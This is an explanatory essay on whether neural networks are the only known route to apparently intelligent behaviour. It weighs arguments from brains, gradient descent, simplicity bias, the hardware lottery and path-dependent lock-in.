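# Are neural networks the only known route to apparently intelligent behaviour, and what would that imply for AI forecasting?

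## What the claim says

A neural network is a collection of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Brains fit that description, with units called neurons, which are cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. The programs behind today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems fit it too, with small calculations for units and stored numbers for connection strengths. Some people infer that neural networks may be the only way to get intelligence, because humans, other clever animals and the chatbots of the 2020s all run on them and nothing else seems to think.

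The inference has no single original source, and people mostly encounter parts of it separately. *Intelligence is not Artificial* states the biological part, that all the "intelligent" brains we know consist of neurons. This is close to a tautology, since a brain is by definition an organ made of neurons. It is harder to say whether anything without a brain, living or mechanical, also counts as intelligent.

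### How an artificial neural network works

The simplest artificial neuron is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s. It takes several inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number called its weight, and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the output is 1; otherwise it is 0. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, gives the example of deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. The inputs are good weather, company and a nearby station, with weights of 6, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 5. Good weather alone gives 6, so the output is 1. Bad weather with company and a station gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the output is 0. If the threshold were 3, the output in the second case would be 1, but company alone would still give 0 because its weight is only 2.

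The model is loosely based on biology. Keller (2025) explains in a University of Edinburgh lecture that a living neuron combines its inputs in the cell body and may fire if they reach a threshold. Some inputs make the neuron more likely to fire, and others, which negative weights imitate, make it less likely. People disagree about how broadly to define "neural network".

The claim that neural networks are the only route has to be about what engineers, or evolution, can find in practice rather than what is computable in principle, because artificial neural networks and ordinary computers can each simulate the other. A perceptron with two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a threshold of −3 outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. This makes it a NAND gate, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. A large enough network of perceptrons can therefore reproduce any digital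 circuit, including one that runs a conventional chess program. Ordinary computers, in turn, run artificial neural networks every day.

Nobody has to choose the weights by hand, because training finds them from examples by making small corrections. This requires that a small change in a weight produce a small change in the output. Perceptrons don't meet this requirement, because a tiny change in a weight can flip a unit from 0 to 1 and disrupt everything downstream. The usual remedy is a smooth unit, which subtracts the threshold from the weighted sum to get $z$ and outputs $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This output rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping.

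If the festival unit, with its threshold of 5, receives good weather and no other input, $z$ is 6 − 5 = 1 and the output is 0.731. The textbook measures the error for a single example as half the squared gap between the right answer and the output, so if the right answer is 1, the error is 0.036. Calculus gives the slope of that error for each adjustable number. The error falls at a rate of about 0.053 as the weather weight goes up, and at the same rate as the threshold comes down. The other two weights make no difference because their inputs are 0. Adjusting each number by the size of its slope raises the weather weight from 6 to 6.053 and lowers the threshold from 5 to 4.947. The output then rises to 0.751 and the error falls to 0.031.

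Gradient descent is that step repeated many times, on every weight at once and over many examples. The textbook compares it to a ball rolling down into a valley, where height is the error and position is the current setting of the weights. With billions of weights, solving directly for the lowest point is hopeless. Like the units, the error measure has to be smooth so that a small change in the weights changes it. The number of correct answers hardly ever changes after such a small adjustment, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

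A larger network reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, a middle layer of 15 units, and ten outputs, one for each digit, which makes 11,935 weights and thresholds. The training images come from the handwriting of 250 people and the test images from a different 250. The textbook's 74-line program, which trains networks of this kind, gets over 96 per cent of digits right without anyone having to describe what each digit looks like. Deep learning means training networks of many layers, usually by gradient descent. Gradient descent also underlies a lot of other machine learning, as 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* points out, so some of the credit that networks receive may belong to the training method.

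In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of on-off neurons that could compute logical functions, though a designer had to set the weights by hand, as *Rosenblatt's Perceptron* notes. Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron and its learning rule in 1957 and published them in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, on the limits of single-layer networks, and neural networks fell out of favour for reasons people still dispute. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to compute how changing each weight in a multilayer network affects its error. In 2012 a deep network from Hinton's group won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which most large language models now use.

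### Symbols, search and mixtures

Symbolic AI works on explicit symbols and rules that people can read. Pamela McCorduck describes its early landmarks in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*. The Logic Theorist of 1956 proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and found a shorter proof than theirs for one of them. DENDRAL, begun in the mid-1960s, worked out the composition of organic molecules. It was the first expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge in explicit form. In McCorduck's account, an expert system has a store of expertise, a store of data about the case at hand, and an "inference engine" that draws conclusions from both.

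Search means trying many possible moves, proofs or programs and keeping the best. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives the example of planning a route by testing every single turn, then every pair of turns, then every three, until one sequence reaches the destination. The answers are easy to verify, but the number of combinations quickly becomes enormous, so practical programs use rules of thumb to decide what to try first. Search guided by enough of these rules beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. Bennett contrasts search with what he calls approximation, which covers most of modern machine learning and involves adjusting a model until its outputs roughly match the data. Approximation copes well with noise and with huge numbers of possibilities, but it is unreliable and hard to interpret, and it needs many examples.

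A hybrid system divides the work between neural networks and symbolic or search components. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, used search to explore sequences of moves and deep networks to estimate which were likely to win. AlphaGeometry pairs a network with a symbolic reasoner to solve geometry problems. With hybrids, the claim that every intelligent system is a neural network can be confused with the much weaker claim that every intelligent system contains one.

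The frontier systems of late 2026 raise the same problem. They are large language models and their close relatives, which are transformers with enormous numbers of weights. Gradient descent first tunes the weights to predict text, and often images and sound, then tunes them again towards answers that people or automatic checks reward. Ordinary software around the network lets it look things up, run programs and keep notes. Developers publish few architectural details, so this description is more certain for the family than for any single product. Whether to call such a system a neural network or a hybrid is partly a choice. Bennett counted OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid because its chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes out before answering) adds a structured process to approximation. One could reply that the same network writes the steps. The case for "hybrid" is clearer when a model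 writes a program and hands it to a conventional interpreter, because a symbolic component then does part of the computation.

### Appearing intelligent

The claim concerns systems that *appear* intelligent, judged by their behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use the words, and replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The test was broad from the start. Its sample questions include a chess problem, and Turing thought the format suited almost any field of human endeavour.

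The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the habit behind such judgements the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People often do this with chess programs, for example when they expect a program to save its queen because it "wants" to win. The stance is justified to the extent that its predictions are correct, regardless of how the thing works internally.

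In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects that Turing meant his game as a device in a philosophical argument, and that tests modelled on it leave unreliable human judges to define intelligence. This objection seems right about measuring progress. It is weaker against a claim about appearances, but it does mean that two careful people can disagree about which systems are apparently intelligent, and so about whether the claim holds.

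Turing had noticed the instability. In a 1948 report quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He added that if we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to imagine that it is intelligent.

This is called the "AI effect" when it is applied to whole fields of research. People tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a program can do it. Larry Tesler writes in his *CV* that his wording, from about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and that people usually misquote it as a remark about artificial intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists arithmetic, memory capacity, chess and theorem proving as indicators of intelligence that fell out of use after machines overtook people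 at them.

The claim about neural networks could become true by definition if people stop counting a task as needing intelligence once they learn how a program does it. Chess was discounted in this way after search programs came to play it superbly, and so were the tasks done by theorem provers and expert systems. The remaining examples are brains and the most recent systems, which happen to be neural networks. Finding only neural networks among them would then reflect how the other examples were excluded.

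The effect also applies to neural networks. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that people increasingly say "facial recognition" where they once said "AI", and the best face recognisers are neural networks. Applied evenly, the effect would remove every machine from the list, so it favours neural networks only if people apply it to older programs but not to newer ones.

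Sometimes, however, there is a good reason to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers used to argue that progress on chess would bring insights useful well beyond the game, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* reports that it did not. It is reasonable to reclassify a task after learning that it needs less general ability than people assumed. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines the AI effect as what happens to tasks that machines solve without full-fledged intelligence, and it recommends judging specialised systems by their tasks and general systems by their abilities. A fair assessment sets its standard before looking at how the machine works, and states whether that standard includes the ability to do many kinds of task.

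### Four claims that people run together

Treating breadth as a separate condition splits the original inference into four claims. In these claims, "neural network" includes brains as well as programs, and "practicable" means achievable with the people, money and time that could plausibly be available.

| Claim | Content | What would refute it | Implies | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Every system that has so far appeared intelligent is a neural network. | One system without a neural network that appeared intelligent | General-systems | Necessity, next-system |
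| General-systems | Every system that has so far appeared intelligent across many unrelated tasks is a neural network. | One system without a neural network that appeared intelligent across many unrelated tasks | None of the others | Historical, necessity, next-system |
| Necessity | No practicable route to general intelligence exists other than neural networks. | A general intelligence reached by another route, or strong evidence that such a route is practicable | Next-system, if human-level AI arrives at all and networks make up most of it; general-systems, if broad apparent intelligence counts as general intelligence | Historical |
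| Next-system | The first human-level AI will be built mainly from neural networks. | A first human-level AI that consists mainly of something else | None of the others | Historical, general-systems, necessity |

The historical claim is the easiest to refute, since a single chess program might do it, but that program would not refute the general-systems claim. Neither claim shows that neural networks are necessary, because both describe existing systems, while necessity concerns every route anyone could practicably take, including those nobody has seriously tried. Neural Networks and Deep Learning, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, leaves the matter open, saying that neural networks, "or some other approach based on digital computers", may one day yield thinking machines.

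Papert described a related mistake in his 1988 essay for the Daedalus issue. He thought symbolic researchers and neural network researchers were each looking for one universal mechanism of intelligence. Allen Newell, a leading symbolic researcher, believed he was close to formulating all knowledge as rules in a special kind of program. Papert objected that a shared mechanism need not explain the systems that share it. How life began in a primeval soup doesn't explain how a tiger looks, and the presence of neurons in every clever animal might likewise explain rather little about what makes the animal clever. Papert admitted he wasn't neutral, having co-written *Perceptrons*, but the logical point doesn't depend on his neutrality.

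The next-system claim is weaker than the claim that neural networks are necessary, and it is more useful to a forecaster. Neural networks could be the first to produce apparently intelligent behaviour even if several other methods could also produce it.

There are now three competing views of neural networks' lead. The first is that something about the way they represent and learn things suits them to intelligence. The second is that they lead because the available hardware suited them, funding was concentrated on them, and researchers copied brains and each other. The third is that they are a large part of the answer, but general intelligence will also need other kinds of components.

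## The case that neural networks are special

The first of those views starts from the observation that natural selection and engineers both arrived at large networks of simple units that learn from experience. Natural selection had only cells to work with and kept whatever helped animals survive and breed, while engineers used silicon and kept whatever scored well or sold well. If dozens of different designs were equally good and equally easy to find, the two searches would probably have settled on different ones, so the agreement suggests that good designs are scarce or that this one is unusually easy to find. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the searches were, given that engineers had seen brains before they began, and on how many times nervous systems evolved.

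In *The Astonishing Convergence of AI and the Human Brain*, Mumford (2020) gives his impression that all future artificial intelligence "will be driven to use similar structures" to the brain's, possibly with some enhancements. Mumford, a mathematician with a long interest in vision, emphasises scale. Most organisations need rebuilding when they grow a thousandfold. The mammalian cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, grows from about 13 million neurons in a mouse to about 16 billion in a human with hardly any change in its six layers, its main cell types or its links to the rest of the brain. Artificial networks also scale easily. Mumford demonstrates training to audiences with a network of 12 weights, which learns to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. OpenAI also used gradient descent to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which had 175 billion weights.

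The biological half of this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because mice and humans inherited their cortex from a common ancestor. It shows that one design can grow enormously, which matters, but it doesn't show that several independent searches arrived at the same design.

Mumford used to think that all reasoning needs explicit diagrams of structure, like the parse trees that show how the words of a sentence group together. Then John Hewitt and Christopher Manning examined BERT, a Google transformer that had learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, but had never been taught grammar. BERT turns each word into a long list of numbers, and Hewitt and Manning looked for a way to compress those lists so that the distance between two words matched the number of links between them in the parse tree. With about 20 numbers per word, they could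 recover the tree with 80 per cent accuracy. Mumford concluded that the diagrams may exist only implicitly, inside the network. The experiment shows that BERT's lists of numbers contain grammatical information, but it is less direct evidence that BERT relies on that information.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, emphasises prediction. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he recalls that nobody expected a very good next-word predictor to turn into a real AI, and thinks that this seemingly happened in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google language model. *Ourselves*, a chapter of the book's online edition from Antikythera, describes the trick behind intelligence as "simple, generic, and universal", and says it consists of repeatedly predicting the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. On this account, the cortex has similar wiring in its sensory and motor areas because they all do the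 same job. The visual area predicts what the eyes will see next, which requires information about eye movements, while the area that moves the eyes predicts where they will look, which requires information about what is interesting in the scene.

Events since 2020 have supported this view. Mumford wrote that year that transformers had made no impressive headway in vision. By the end of 2024, many of the best systems for images and sound used them, according to Antikythera's *Transformers*, another chapter of the book. But prediction is a task, and the argument doesn't show that only neural networks can do it. Agüera y Arcas himself thinks that single bacteria, which have no neurons, predict. In an interview with Poggio Lab, he also rejects the idea that making transformers larger solves every problem.

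### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

The argument from two searches is stronger if the brain is one general learner, because evolution and engineers would then have found similar methods as well as similar parts. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex applies a single general procedure to whatever signals it receives. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, presents a theory of the mind based on this idea.

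Cannell argues against the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who see the mind as a collection of specialised, mostly innate programs, each shaped by a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces or watching for predators. Cannell thinks the genome supplies a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that experience supplies almost everything else. He took the success of deep learning as support, writing that it proved that simple architectures plus universal learning are a path to artificial general intelligence, "and perhaps the only viable path".

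Part of Cannell's case is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. He puts the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses. The genome has roughly 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so one bit per synapse would take more than 16,000 genomes. Evolution must therefore have encoded rules for laying out big regions, and Cannell adds that short rules are far easier for evolution to find. Much skill could still be innate, since short rules can produce elaborate structures. One commenter on the post pointed out that the infants of various mammals manage complex behaviour soon after birth.

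The most famous evidence comes from ferrets. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment in which surgeons redirected the optic nerves of ferrets, soon after birth, into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, which is typical of the visual cortex, and neighbouring cells preferred similar angles. A companion experiment tested how the animals interpreted the signals. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, presenting the lights only to the normal side. When they later presented lights only to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly responded as they had learned to respond to light.

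The kind of signal that arrives early in life therefore strongly influences what a patch of cortex becomes, but the experiments don't establish that the cortex is uniform. The rewired area's map of angles was less orderly than a normal one, and its long-range connections fell somewhere between the auditory and visual patterns, so the tissue kept some of its original character. The experiments also compared only two sensory areas, which makes them weak evidence about the regions behind planning or language. Another explanation is that each patch of cortex might carry several innate programs and switch on the one that suits its input, much as a stem cell turns into skin or muscle depending on its surroundings. If such programs exist, a ferret's auditory cortex has an ancestral visual one.

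Cannell's other examples avoid that problem because none of our ancestors had these skills. Blind people can learn a crude form of sight from a device that presses patterns on the tongue, and it is hard to believe that humans have an innate program for that. Some also learn to navigate by clicking and listening for echoes, and brain scans taken while they do this show activity in what would normally be visual cortex. These cases are better evidence for a general procedure than the ferrets are, though they still concern only perception.

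The objections also have some merit. The same commenter noted that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a specific and lasting loss, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that damaging a computer also destroys the software on it, learned or not. Swindale (1990), in *Is the cerebral cortex modular*, found very little real evidence for the repeated columns of cells that were supposed to make up the cortex, and suggested that its organisation varies because the information it stores varies. This counts against identical building blocks but, as Swindale recognised, fits a learning network rather well. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* defends, with qualifications, both a modular mind and a single algorithm, which are compatible if one procedure produces different specialised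 modules from different inputs.

If Mountcastle was entirely right, one general procedure running in neural tissue can do a great deal. But the ferret experiments can't show that the procedure needs neurons, because they only tested cortex made of neurons.

### What the Bitter Lesson credits

People making the engineering case often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress stalls, computing gets cheaper, and a more general method that can use the extra computation outperforms theirs.

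Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and neural networks are one way of learning. They feature in his account of speech and vision, but other methods produced some of the successes he describes. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, with little learning. In speech recognition, the early systems that beat those built on hand-coded knowledge used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how one unseen state follows another. His history therefore supports neural networks only as long as they remain the best way to turn computation into performance.

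The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He objected that human ingenuity was still needed, but now went into designing the networks. For example, people designed image networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision systems keep this idea, called convolution. A "general" method can therefore contain some human design, and how much it may contain is a matter of degree.

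### Being able to represent anything is not enough

If networks are special, something about them must explain it. Many people reach first for the universal approximation theorem. In its simplest form, take any continuous function $f$ on a closed box of inputs, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a network with one middle layer of $N$ smooth units such that, for every input $x$ in the box,

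$$\left| f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \right| < \varepsilon .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the festival example, the $w_i$ are the weights on the middle units' inputs, the $b_i$ are those units' thresholds with the sign reversed, and the $a_i$ are the weights on their outputs.

The one-input case shows why. A very large weight makes the S-curve so steep that it is nearly a step. One step up and one step down make a bar, and enough bars of the right heights closely approximate any continuous curve. If the curve never rises or falls faster than one unit per unit of input, 50 bars across an interval of length 1 stay within 0.01 of it, which takes about 100 middle units. The same construction over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit would need $50^{784}$ bars. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it has a practical size or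 that there is a way to find its weights. Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* treats the size of the network as a separate question from what it can approximate.

Other methods have the same guarantee. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. LibreTexts' *Two caveats* notes that Hornik, Stinchcombe and White used a generalisation of that result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, in their 1989 paper on networks. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a fixed answer at the end of each branch, can divide the inputs into boxes as small as anyone likes. Kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new case with stored examples, are also universal if they use a suitable measure of similarity. Since all these methods are universal, universality can't explain why one outperforms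 the others.

Neural networks can need far fewer stored numbers than some other methods. A general cubic polynomial in 784 pixels has about 81 million coefficients, while the digit network has 11,935 numbers. A standard kernel method compares every training example with every other, so a million examples require a table of a trillion similarities. Engineers have shortcuts for both problems, but neural networks avoid these problems by design, because each layer reuses the results of the one before.

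### The price of a gradient

Neural networks have their clearest advantage in finding good weights. Gradient descent needs the slope of the error for every weight. The obvious way to get these slopes is by finite differences, which means measuring the error once, then nudging each weight in turn, measuring the error again and restoring the weight before moving on. With a billion weights, a single step takes a billion and one measurements.

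Backpropagation gets all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network. For example, a simple chain without the S-curves might have an input of 1, a first weight of 2 and a second weight of 3. The middle value is then 2 and the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the gap is 1. With half the squared gap as the error, the error rises at a rate of 1 per unit of output. The second weight multiplies the middle value of 2, so its slope is 1 × 2 = 2. The middle value reaches the output through the weight of 3, so its slope is 1 × 3 = 3. The first weight multiplies the input of 1, so its slope is 3 × 1 = 3, which reuses the slope just found for the middle value. In a large network, thousands of weights share the same intermediate result, and the algorithm computes it only once.

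The backward sweep takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, so computing the whole gradient takes about as long as three forward runs, however many weights there are. If a network has a billion weights and one run takes a hundredth of a second, a step takes 116 days by finite differences and 0.03 seconds by backpropagation. A million steps would take about 317,000 years by finite differences and a little over eight hours by backpropagation. Nudging all the weights at once in a random direction takes only two runs, but in a billion dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the best one.

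Mumford calls the ease of computing these slopes a "small miracle", but it comes from calculus and holds for any calculation built from smooth steps. Some neural networks also fail to benefit from it, so engineers had to find the ones that train well. Older recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. If 1 per cent of that memory fades with each word, 13 per cent remains after 200 words and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The training signal fades in a similar way as it passes back through the text. Transformers avoid this because every word can draw directly on every other word in view.

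Another difficulty for the argument from two searches is that nobody has shown that brains use backpropagation. Cannell admitted that there was little consensus on what they do instead, and Antikythera reports some evidence that they use related learning rules. If brains learn in some quite different way, the efficiency of computing gradients explains why engineers chose neural networks but not why evolution produced them.

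### A preference for simple answers

Mumford's other miracle is that networks with huge numbers of weights usually do almost as well on new data as on their training data. In 2020 he thought nobody had a good explanation for this. One candidate explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on simple rules among those that fit the training data.

A learner needs some such preference. Consider functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros. After the learner has seen the right answer for half the inputs, $2^{64}$ functions still fit perfectly. Exactly half of those return yes on any given unseen input, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess.

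Networks' bias towards simple functions seems to come from the way weights determine behaviour. When a unit has no influence on the output, its incoming weights can take any value, so a vast range of settings produces the same simple function. A complicated function needs many weights to be just right. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on small yes-or-no functions. Random weights produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones, by enough to offset the much greater number of complicated functions. When they chose starting weights that weakened the bias, the networks could still fit their training data but did worse on new cases when the true rule was simple.

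This is good evidence that the bias matters, but weaker evidence that neural networks as such are special. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) also studied networks with random weights and found that the preference for simple functions depends on the network's parts, such as the type of unit and the connections that skip layers. With other parts, a network can favour complicated functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a polynomial with many terms can behave similarly if its training penalises the higher powers more heavily.

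Wilson does consider networks distinctive in some ways, including how widely one approach applies and their ability to learn representations, meaning useful intermediate descriptions of the data. Representation learning is the most plausible candidate for something special. A standard kernel method needs someone to choose its measure of similarity in advance, whereas a network learns its own. In vision, the learned features beat the hand-designed ones that researchers had refined for years.

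### How far these reasons reach

Efficient gradient computation, a useful bias and learned representations all favour systems built from smooth, adjustable steps and trained as a whole. Neural networks are the most successful of these systems, but not the only ones. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl et al., 2023) reconstructed scenes from photographs by representing them as clouds of coloured, translucent blobs. Gradient descent adjusted the position, shape, colour and opacity of each blob. The method uses no neural network, yet it matched the picture quality of the leading neural methods and drew the scenes much faster. This shows that gradient descent can succeed without a neural network, although the resulting system is not intelligent.

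Someone defending the claim that neural networks are special could widen the term "neural network" to cover everything that gradient descent can train. That would make the claim harder to refute but less informative, because a future system trained this way would confirm it even if it bore little resemblance to a brain.

The reasons also describe only an advantage. The claim that neural networks are necessary requires some reason to think that the alternatives would fail even with decades of talent and money behind them. The arithmetic of finite differences gives a reason to expect this of one alternative, tuning a billion numbers one at a time, but it doesn't apply to methods that adjust few numbers or that search for programs and proofs. Natural selection also produced brains without computing a gradient, through mutation and survival over hundreds of millions of years, though that process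 is far too slow for any engineer to follow.

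## The case that hardware, money and imitation explain their lead

Few rivals to neural networks have attracted nearly as much talent and money since 2012, so hardware, funding and imitation might explain the networks' lead. On this view, neural networks clearly work, but several other approaches might have worked too.

### Copying the brain

Engineers and evolution both arrived at neural networks partly because the engineers copied the brain. McCulloch and Pitts called their 1943 paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, and Rosenblatt described the perceptron in the title of his 1958 paper as a model of how the brain stores and organises information.

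Suppose ten different designs could produce intelligence equally well. If evolution and engineers each picked one independently at random, they would match only one time in ten, so a match seems to be evidence that good designs are scarce. But if engineers copied evolution's design, they would match however many good designs there were, so the match would not be evidence of how many there are.

The usual reply is that neural networks copy the brain only loosely. Seymour Papert made this point in Daedalus in 1988, writing that the networks of the day used biological metaphors but didn't depend on technical findings in biology. Today's networks are looser copies still, since neuroscientists haven't agreed on what in the brain, if anything, corresponds to the way a transformer lets words draw directly on one another. Closer copies have mostly done worse, which suggests that resemblance to the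 brain doesn't explain the success of neural networks. Researchers have worked for decades on spiking networks, whose units exchange timed pulses as living neurons do, but no leading language model is known to use one. The company Numenta built learning software on a detailed theory of the cortex, but it never became a serious competitor on the tasks where deep learning succeeded.

This restores some independence, though less than it seems to. Researchers copied the broad idea of many simple units with adjustable connections, which is the feature that the argument from two searches counts as a match. They invented backpropagation and the transformer themselves, but neither has a known match in the brain. Engineers did independently decide to keep networks after trying them. An engineer who gives ten designs an equal try and keeps the best has made an independent choice, even if the brain's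 design was first on the list. A lot therefore depends on whether the alternatives to neural networks got an equal try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the argument that neural networks should be intelligent because they resemble brains in several posts in 2008, when networks were out of fashion. In *Failure By Analogy* he compared a standard artificial network's likeness to a brain with a voodoo doll's likeness to its victim. He argued that sharing a surface feature with something intelligent is no reason to expect intelligence unless we know that the feature is what makes the original work. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he objected that symbols and networks were never the only two options, so the failure of one does not support the other.

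Four years later a deep network won the ImageNet contest, and people who had backed neural networks because they resemble the brain seemed to have been right. I think Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because resemblance to the brain would have led people to back the spiking networks too.

 Still, the brain did turn out to be a better guide to where to look than he allowed.

### The hardware lottery

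Whether other designs got an equal chance depends partly on the computers researchers had. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that neural networks first lost this lottery and later won it.

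Neural networks were at a disadvantage on ordinary processors. A central processing unit, or CPU, carries out a few instructions at a time and is good at following branches of the form "if this holds, do that", so it suits programs made of rules. LISP, a programming language for handling lists of symbols that many AI researchers used in the 1980s, also suited such programs. A neural network needs little branching and a great deal of multiplication. The network that reads handwritten digits needs 784 × 15 + 15 × 10 = 11,910 multiplications for one image, and nearly 12 million for a batch of a thousand. The multiplications within a layer don't depend on each other's results, so a machine with thousands of small multipliers could do thousands of them at once, while a CPU has to work through them a few at a time.

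Video game sales funded the development of such a machine. To move a three-dimensional scene across a screen, a computer multiplies the coordinates of every point by the same small grid of numbers, called a matrix, many times a second. Chip companies developed graphics processing units, or GPUs, to do this, and AI researchers repurposed them. AlexNet, the network that won ImageNet in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards sold for gaming. Multiplying by a dense matrix, in which nearly every entry is nonzero, keeps all of a GPU's multipliers busy. A program that explores chess moves or possible proofs usually doesn't, because each step depends on the result of the last, and neighbouring multipliers soon have to perform different operations.

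A method can then seem better than its rivals just because it runs faster on the chips that everyone has. If it runs 50 times faster, its supporters can run 50 experiments while their rivals run one, so they will probably find more improvements, even if the two methods were equally promising to begin with. Their success attracts money for chips that specialise in the same arithmetic, and Hooker warns that this specialisation makes it increasingly costly to pursue unusual ideas.

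*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to transformers, which might crowd out text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing it one word at a time. This is a fair worry about language model design, but it has little bearing on whether anything other than a neural network could be intelligent, because text diffusion models are neural networks too.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. One candidate is hardware for sparse calculations, in which most entries are zero and the chip can skip them. Good algorithms would give manufacturers a reason to build it. But the paper also accepts the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm shapes which tools people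 develop. The researchers with the most influence over the next chip are therefore likely to be those whose methods already dominate.

Hooker's account explains the timing of deep learning well, since most of the field's central ideas were decades old when suitable chips arrived. It explains less well why networks beat everything else. GPUs also speed up kernel methods, which depend on dense matrices such as a table of similarities between examples, yet networks overtook them in vision. Symbolic AI had favourable hardware too in the 1980s, when companies sold computers designed specifically to run LISP, but it did not produce general intelligence.

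### How a small lead becomes permanent

An early advantage can grow by itself, whatever caused it. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily efficient. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, reproduce his numerical example in order to criticise it. These are some of the payoffs:

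| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 34 |

The first newcomer can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. After ten people have chosen A, the next can get 11 from A or still only 4 from B. After a hundred, the figures are 20 and 4, so nobody has a reason to switch. Yet B would have matched A if each had 30 adopters, and beaten it if each had 40. If the same hundred people had chosen B, the next newcomer would get 34, so the group ended up with less even though everyone chose sensibly.

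In AI, the adopters are researchers, who can expect better results from an approach as others share code, train students and build suitable chips.

In the table, A is bound to win because the first newcomer prefers it. In Arthur's model (*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, 1983), chance decides the winner, because two types of people with opposite tastes arrive in random order. Suppose each person's taste is worth 5 points and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's payoff. While neither technology leads by more than five adopters, people follow their own taste and the lead changes at random. Once a lead exceeds five, even people with the opposite taste join the leader, so the lead can only grow. Arthur showed that one technology is certain to take over eventually, but that even an observer who knows everyone's tastes can't predict which.

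He warned historians that if technologies improve with use, a dominant technology's superiority may be a result of its adoption rather than the cause, as we tend to assume. His example is the petrol car, which gained a small, temporary edge over steam between 1896 and 1898. He thought steam might have been the better choice if engineers had developed it properly. Someone who explains the dominance of neural networks by their excellent performance in 2026 may be making the same mistake.

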